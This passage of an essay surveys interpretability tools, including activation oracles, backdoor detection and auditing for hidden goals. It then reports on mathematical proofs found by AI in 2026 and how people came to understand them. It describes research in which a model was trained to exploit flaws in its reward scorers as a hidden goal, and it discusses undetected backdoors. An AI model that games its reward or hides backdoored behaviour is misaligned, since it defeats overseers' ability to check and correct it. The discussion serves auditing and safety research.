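Developers could use a second language model, called an activation oracle, that takes a model's internal activity as input and describes it in ordinary language. Researchers can train the oracle on examples of activity whose meaning they know, then ask it about new ones. Unlike a probe, it doesn't need a separate training run for every concept.

Evans told Qureshi that the results so far are mixed. Oracles have recovered information that a model was hiding, but they also hallucinate, making up descriptions that sound right. A reader can't tell accurate descriptions from made-up ones by their style.

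Evans also doubts that oracles can find an inactive backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. An oracle might notice the backdoor once the trigger activates it. Before that, the behaviour is stored in the model's weights, but the model's activity on ordinary text may show no sign of it.

Asking the model about itself is probably not enough. According to Anthropic's summary of a July 2026 paper, carried on RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Claude can report on and reason with only a small set of its internal representations, and a much larger amount of automatic processing lies beneath them. If the two routes for adding 36 and 59 are part of that automatic processing, the model could not have described them even if it answered truthfully.

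Another kind of describing model may reveal some of that hidden part. In a forum comment, Viswanath reports adding concepts to a Llama model's activity, outside the part that the model can report on. The model answered that nothing was there, but the added activity still affected its behaviour, and Anthropic's tool for putting activity into words could read it. This is one person's informal experiment, but it suggests that any such description can be tested by changing the activity it describes and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match.

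### Whether developers can now see strategies coming

In a 2021 paper, Anthropic researchers hoped that interpretability might explain known problems and perhaps anticipate those of models not yet built. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) recalls this aim in response to the new work on neurons. The explanations have improved a great deal since 2021, but there is much less evidence that interpretability can anticipate problems in future models.

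Lindsey and colleagues say that many of the mechanisms they found surprised them, though they had not formally recorded their expectations. They guessed wrong about how the model wrote a couplet, even though they work at the company that trained it. They expect such mechanisms to become harder to predict as models become more capable.

Some forecasts work at very short range. Someone who saw the "rabbit" features at the line break could have predicted the last word of the line before the model had written the first. Written reasoning can give an earlier warning, because a model usually has to work through a complicated plan in writing before it acts. Evans thinks reading this reasoning is useful for detecting emergent misalignment in current models, though it doesn't always reveal the misalignment. In both cases, the developer learns of a plan only once the model has started to form it.

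Developers can also predict a model's behavior in new examples of a situation they have already studied. The cosine trace implied that a different suggested answer would produce different steps, and it did. With Guo and colleagues' rule about odds, developers can make a similar prediction without looking inside the model.

Two experiments on hidden behaviour come closest to foresight. In the first, Anthropic researchers trained a model to get high scores from the automated scorers that developers use in training, including by exploiting their supposed flaws. One such flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these flaws that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic. When they gave the model the same text without the conversation format, the feature was active only once. An auditor who noticed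 the feature could have become suspicious before reading any strange recipes. But Lindsey and colleagues already knew about the hidden goal when they found the feature.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of models before and after additional training, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Because the comparison used the weights, it did not require setting off a trigger first, so it is more promising than an activation oracle for finding inactive backdoors. However, other researchers had deliberately created these behaviours, which were of types the field already knew.

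None of these studies describes developers finding a new kind of strategy inside a model, predicting that it would appear, and then seeing it appear. Lindsey and colleagues write that if their methods found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only very modest evidence of its safety, because they could easily have missed a problem. A better test would be to examine a model before release, publish a list of predicted behaviours that nobody has yet seen in it, and count how many of them users later report.

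## Mathematical proofs found by AI in 2026

A language model's written reasoning can be an inaccurate account of how the model reached its answer. This matters less in mathematics, because people can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. In 2026 AI systems settled hundreds of open mathematical problems. Computers checked many of the proofs line by line, but at first hardly anyone could explain why the proofs worked.

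### What a proof checker establishes

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) presents the definition of a proof that David Hilbert gave about a century ago. A proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, "A" and "if A, then B". Checking such a list takes no insight, so a program can do it. Many mathematicians use Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs.

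For example, the first n odd numbers always add up to n² (1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 = 4²). A proof could go like this:

1. The first odd number is 1, which equals 1².
2. If the first n odd numbers add up to n², then adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)².
3. The formula is therefore true for 1, so it is true for 2, so it is true for 3, and so on for every n.

Lean would confirm that the algebra in the second step is correct and that Lean's rules allow the third step. If the author had written the next odd number as 2n + 3, Lean would have rejected the proof.

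Someone can accept all three steps and still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares. Coins can show the connection. Adding three coins in an L shape around a single coin makes a 2-by-2 square, and adding five more around that makes a 3-by-3 square. Each successive odd number is the number of coins in the border that turns one square into the next. Lean can check the proof without this picture, and a reader who knows only that the proof passed doesn't learn how the odd numbers form squares.

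The picture behind three steps is fairly easy to find, but AI proofs can be much longer. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The formal proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof took up more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge released the code before any formal written paper. Reading it for eight hours a day, at five minutes a page, would take about seven years.

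Computer checking catches errors that specialists miss. In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a statement about the limits of quantum computers. They retracted it after Paata Ivanishvili found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma, as Aaronson records in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*. Lean would not have accepted a proof with that flaw.

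O'Neil (2012) claimed in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that an argument is a proof only if its author can readily convince other mathematicians. Before proof checkers, an author usually did this by getting them to follow the argument. Now mathematicians can be convinced that a theorem is true without being able to follow any of its proof.

### The release of October 6

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published solutions to 377 open questions (Aaronson counts 372 results) from nearly every branch of mathematics in 722 papers. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that an unreleased model wrote all the papers and that a person edited only one. OpenAI had formally verified about half of the results in Lean by that date. The formal proofs revealed no errors by the model, but a handful exposed mistakes in earlier mathematical literature.

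The model attempted roughly 4,000 problems and solved about 9%. An average solution took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. A month earlier, the company had used 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing to solve one famous problem about the flow of fluids. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently almost none of the proofs were yet understood by any human.

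### Who predicted what

Progress soon overtook several people's assessments of what AI could do in mathematics. In January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that current models were at "about the level of a contest problem" (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge). In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. In August, less than two months before the October release, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, 2026) acknowledged this result but still judged AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

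On the evening before the Riemann announcement, someone at a dinner asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of that anymore, since AI had already proved a weaker version. His caution was justified, but he had not predicted that the proof would appear the next morning.

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of which problems the model would solve. Aaronson was surprised that the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was missing from the October release, and wondered whether it was so much harder than the problems the model had solved. Another company's system proved it within weeks. OpenAI had little need for such forecasts because attempting a problem took so few resources. A forecaster who predicted failure on all 4,000 problems would have been right about 91% of the time, but would have missed every problem the model solved.

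There are far better records of what answers people expected, since a conjecture is a public forecast with a date on it. Aaronson's posts mention these:

| Question | What specialists expected | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does randomness help programs with very little memory? | No, with hardly any doubt | No |
| Is the Unique Games Conjecture true? | Opinion was divided | Yes |
| Is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture true? | Its authors thought so | Yes |
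| Can a quantum computer carry out any operation quickly if it has the right classical lookup table? | Most thought not | Yes |
| Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω steps. What is ω? | Many were extremely confident that it was 2 | 9/4 |

The last two answers contradicted majority opinion or confident forecasts. The posts are not a fair sample, because a blogger is more likely to mention an answer that surprised people. But the matrix result is a clear case of overconfidence. Aaronson (2026) says in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had doubted his colleagues for decades, though only because he saw no strong argument either way.

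In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture in computer science, from 97% to 95% after AI refuted a stronger conjecture about how long a standard logic problem takes to solve. A proof of a related conjecture in November raised his confidence to 96%.

The method of proving that related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, was also hard to foresee. The determinant of a 2-by-2 matrix is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For large matrices, the determinant is easy to calculate, and the conjecture implies that the permanent is not. A long research programme called Geometric Complexity Theory had aimed at a closely related question, but when Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs on the same day, neither proof used that approach. From what little he had understood, Aaronson thought both proofs compressed the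 calculation in a highly nontrivial way and then used diagonalisation, a method that constructs something different from every item on a list.

Diagonalisation is an old method that avoids a known obstacle to many other approaches. A specialist might well have guessed that a proof would use it, but would still have had to find the compression. The similarity between the two proofs suggests that this route is natural for current AI systems, even if mathematicians had not found it.

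### The Unique Games Conjecture

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns systems of equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3, where only the remainders after division by a fixed large number p matter. If all the equations can be true at once, the system is easy to solve by choosing a value for one variable and working out the others from it. But if 1% of the equations are wrong, errors spread. If the wrong equations are scattered at random, a chain of 100 equations has only about a 37% chance of avoiding them all.

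Subhash Khot conjectured that even when some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. If he is right, the best approximation methods known for many practical problems are essentially the best possible.

Rumours of an AI proof reached specialists weeks before OpenAI published it. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of MIT, a leading expert on the Unique Games Conjecture, received a text on September 11 asking whether he was close to settling it. He thought it was a joke, but learned from later messages that OpenAI supposedly had a proof. Three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own.

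Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. On the night of the release, she texted him that the paper was "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied. The proof used a "completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, which she called "alien craziness". She still thought a different code might give a more natural proof.

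A code here is a long table that represents a possible solution to a problem known to be hard. Each equation compares two entries in the table. The table has to satisfy nearly all the equations if it represents a real solution, and very few if no solution exists. Anyone who could solve the equations approximately could solve the original problem.

By late October, Moshkovitz had spent several weeks working on the proof with Khot, Minzer, Johan Håstad and others, and with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The abstract of her talk, which Aaronson (2026) reproduces in *Podcast about the Topic*, describes the innovation as "Hadamard with a noise test". Specialists know both parts well, and a small example shows why they are hard to combine.

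The simplest form of the Hadamard code represents a string of 0s and 1s as a table with one entry for every possible selection of positions in the string. Each entry records whether the selected positions contain an odd or even number of 1s. A noise test compares the entries for two selections that differ slightly at random, and passes if they match. Suppose the second selection differs from the first at each position with a 1% chance. If the string has a single 1, the two entries differ only 1% of the time. But if it has a hundred 1s, they differ about 43% of the time, so a correct table will usually fail a long series of these tests.

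The proof's new code overcomes this conflict. Moshkovitz's phrase is therefore a domain explanation, though a very compressed one, because a specialist can learn from it what is new and where the difficulty lay. Explaining how the construction works takes much longer. In a two-hour technical talk, she spent the first hour on background and the second on the construction.

### Three results that people understood sooner

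People understood the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture much faster. The conjecture concerns formulas that take yes-or-no inputs and always give a value between 0 and 1. An input's influence is roughly how much the value changes, on average, when that input flips. A formula's degree, d, is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any term. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured in 2009 that if such a formula varies appreciably, at least one input has an influence of at least one divided by some fixed power of d, regardless of the number of inputs.

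Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains how this result limits quantum computers. If a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, the probability that it answers "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit of the input, substitute its value into the polynomial and repeat. Once no influential bit is left, the polynomial is nearly constant, so the computer can estimate the probability of a "yes". This works for most random inputs, so on these a quantum computer cannot need exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

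Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the startup found the proof by running an unreleased Anthropic model in its own research system. For yes-or-no questions, the proof means that a quantum computer can need exponentially fewer reads of its input than an ordinary computer only if the input has some structure, such as the repeating pattern used to factor large numbers, as Swayne reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The theorem guarantees that at least one input bit has an influence of about 1/d⁶ on the quantum algorithm's output, where d is twice the number of reads. For an algorithm that reads its input ten times, that could be as little as one in 64 million, so the theorem does not promise a fast ordinary algorithm in practice.

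Two days after the announcement, Aaronson linked to an exposition of the proof by Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan. He had not yet understood the proof himself and said he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. The company had told him about the proof several weeks before the announcement, and the four specialists probably had early access too, so they likely had more than two days to write the exposition.

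The minimum spanning tree problem is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. On November 23, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that always takes time proportional to the size of the network. Earlier methods either used randomness or were very slightly slower. They credited the main ideas entirely to an OpenAI model. They said that they had verified the argument and then worked "to simplify and clarify the treatment", so at least three people understood the proof before it was published.

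Anthropic's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem was short enough to read quickly. When a globe spins, its axis and the plane of its equator stay in place, although the points on the equator move within that plane. Mathematicians call the axis and the plane invariant subspaces of the rotation. The problem is whether every operator of a certain type on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles like ordinary space) has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. A closed subspace contains every point its members get arbitrarily close to.

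The operator that shifts an infinite list of numbers one place to the right and puts a zero in front has an invariant subspace, the lists that begin with zero, because shifting one of these lists gives another. Claude found an operator with no such subspace. From any starting point except zero, applying it repeatedly and combining the results gets arbitrarily close to every point in the space. A short sketch by the checking site Go Check Yourself describes the operator's general form, stacked blocks that each shift a little, but doesn't explain why it works.

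The proof is only five pages long (Antipov 2026, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*), and its Lean version has 3,753 lines. Cătălin Badea published a written walkthrough within days. The result contradicted two 2023 preprints that had argued that every such operator has an invariant subspace. One was by Per Enflo, who had constructed a famous counterexample for a broader class of spaces in the 1980s.

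Given those older counterexamples, the Lean proof would have shown nothing new if its definitions had accidentally allowed the broader class. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) traced each definition and confirmed that the statement was about Hilbert spaces. The auditors ran the proof through three separate checkers, and all accepted it. They also deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed. The proof then failed, as it should have, because every operator has an invariant subspace if the subspace need not be closed.

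| Result | Published | Who understood it and when |
|---|---|---|
| Unique Games | October 6 | Moshkovitz and colleagues, after about three weeks |
| Aaronson–Ambainis | November 6 | Specialists, by November 8 at the latest |
| Minimum spanning tree | November 23 | The three human authors, before publication |
| Invariant subspaces | December 2 | Anthropic's researchers before publication, and Badea within days |

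The Unique Games proof may well contain the strangest idea of the four, but it was also the worst presented. People had edited the text of two of the others before they appeared. Some of the difference in the table therefore comes from how much editing the papers received rather than from how well people can grasp the ideas.

### Whether understanding will follow

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, worries that publishing proofs in bulk cuts off the follow-up work that a solution normally leads to. Shortly before the release, he wrote that companies were harvesting solutions "at large scale in an unsustainable fashion" and leaving entire fields less fertile. He does not oppose AI, and thinks mathematicians could use it in ways that preserve this work. Quanta Magazine quotes an online joke that compares the release to publishing the last ten minutes of 500 unseen films.

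Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin expects mathematicians to study the new results and find uses for many of them. "There's no hurry and it will all get done," he wrote. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon thought OpenAI was generally right to publish, because keeping secrets is against the spirit of mathematics.

If each of the 377 results took four specialists a month, the whole release would need about 126 person-years, which looks manageable for a field with many thousands of researchers. But only a few of them know any one area well, and new results keep arriving. In November, Aaronson said he was fatigued and wondered when, if ever, people would have time to digest all the results. He thought it might take years to understand the solutions. The famous conjectures attracted experts immediately, so they are poor evidence of what will happen to an obscure result in the same release.

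Tao's concern is also about what people learn before they reach a solution. Some researchers built research programmes around the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture and proved many special cases. Someone who studies the finished proof may understand it fully without developing the other tools that a failed attempt would have required. Being patient, as Ellenberg is, doesn't resolve this part of the objection. On the other hand, Aaronson thinks humans would very likely have proved the conjecture given some more years. If so, people who wanted the answer got it years sooner.

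The mathematician David Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, argued in April that understanding is the real product of mathematics. His example is one of his own theorems, which was easy to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding a framework in which to state it. Other mathematicians adopted the definitions, which now appear in a 700-page book, but his reputation came mostly from using one of the definitions to solve a well-known problem. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, likewise describes human understanding as the product of mathematical work, with theorems and proofs as the residue.

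Bessis is persuasive about what mathematicians value, but that doesn't mean AI supplies only the less valuable part. The new code in the Unique Games proof is a concept as well as a step, much like the definitions he is proud of. Moshkovitz also identified two ingredients that may be useful elsewhere, one of them a simple quadratic formula that behaves "like a linear". If people use these to prove other theorems, they will have learned something from the model, as Krenn's group did when it used Melvin's idea to design new experiments.

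Whether mathematicians explain AI-found proofs depends partly on what universities reward. Bessis quotes the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who dismissed exposition as "work for second-rate minds". Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving new and compelling "motivated explanations" the academic credit traditionally given to new proofs. This seems sensible, especially since the people best able to explain a proof are often those who hoped to find it themselves. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes his mixed feelings when OpenAI's model settled a problem he had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student.

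### Attempts to digest the proofs

Most of the explanations so far have come from people, in Badea's walkthrough, the exposition by Blanc and colleagues, and Moshkovitz's talks. Mathematicians have also begun to organise. On the day of OpenAI's release, one group announced Hexagon, a new repository for research papers, where Badea published his walkthrough. Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations from the Harvard CMSA summit on Math and AI* (2026) describes a two-day meeting of 32 mathematicians, whose five working groups included one on formal proofs and one on how to evaluate and publish research.

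AI has helped with the explanations too. On her first night with the Unique Games paper, Moshkovitz asked Astra what one component of the proof achieved. Astra combined claims scattered throughout the paper into a reasonable answer. This is useful evidence because she knew the field well enough to judge the answer. But she later studied the proof with leading experts, so it is unclear how much of her eventual understanding came from the model. Someone with less background might have accepted a wrong answer that sounded just as reasonable.

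Lean can catch some of these mistakes. If an AI-written explanation says that a component has a certain property, someone can state the property formally and check it in Lean. Lean cannot check whether this component is the main idea, or whether an easier approach would have failed. Nobody appears to have tested whether mathematicians who read AI-written explanations can adapt a proof to a new problem better than those who read only the original paper.

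Progress on these problems has continued even though people have not caught up. In October OpenAI's model found a way to multiply n × n matrices in about n^(9/4) steps, and in November the company published a proof that no method can do substantially better. Its November paper on the Fourier transform, a standard tool for analysing signals, improved on the method the company had published seven weeks earlier and showed that little further improvement is possible. Aaronson wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, but acknowledges that people could leave AI to understand and apply the new ideas as well as find them.
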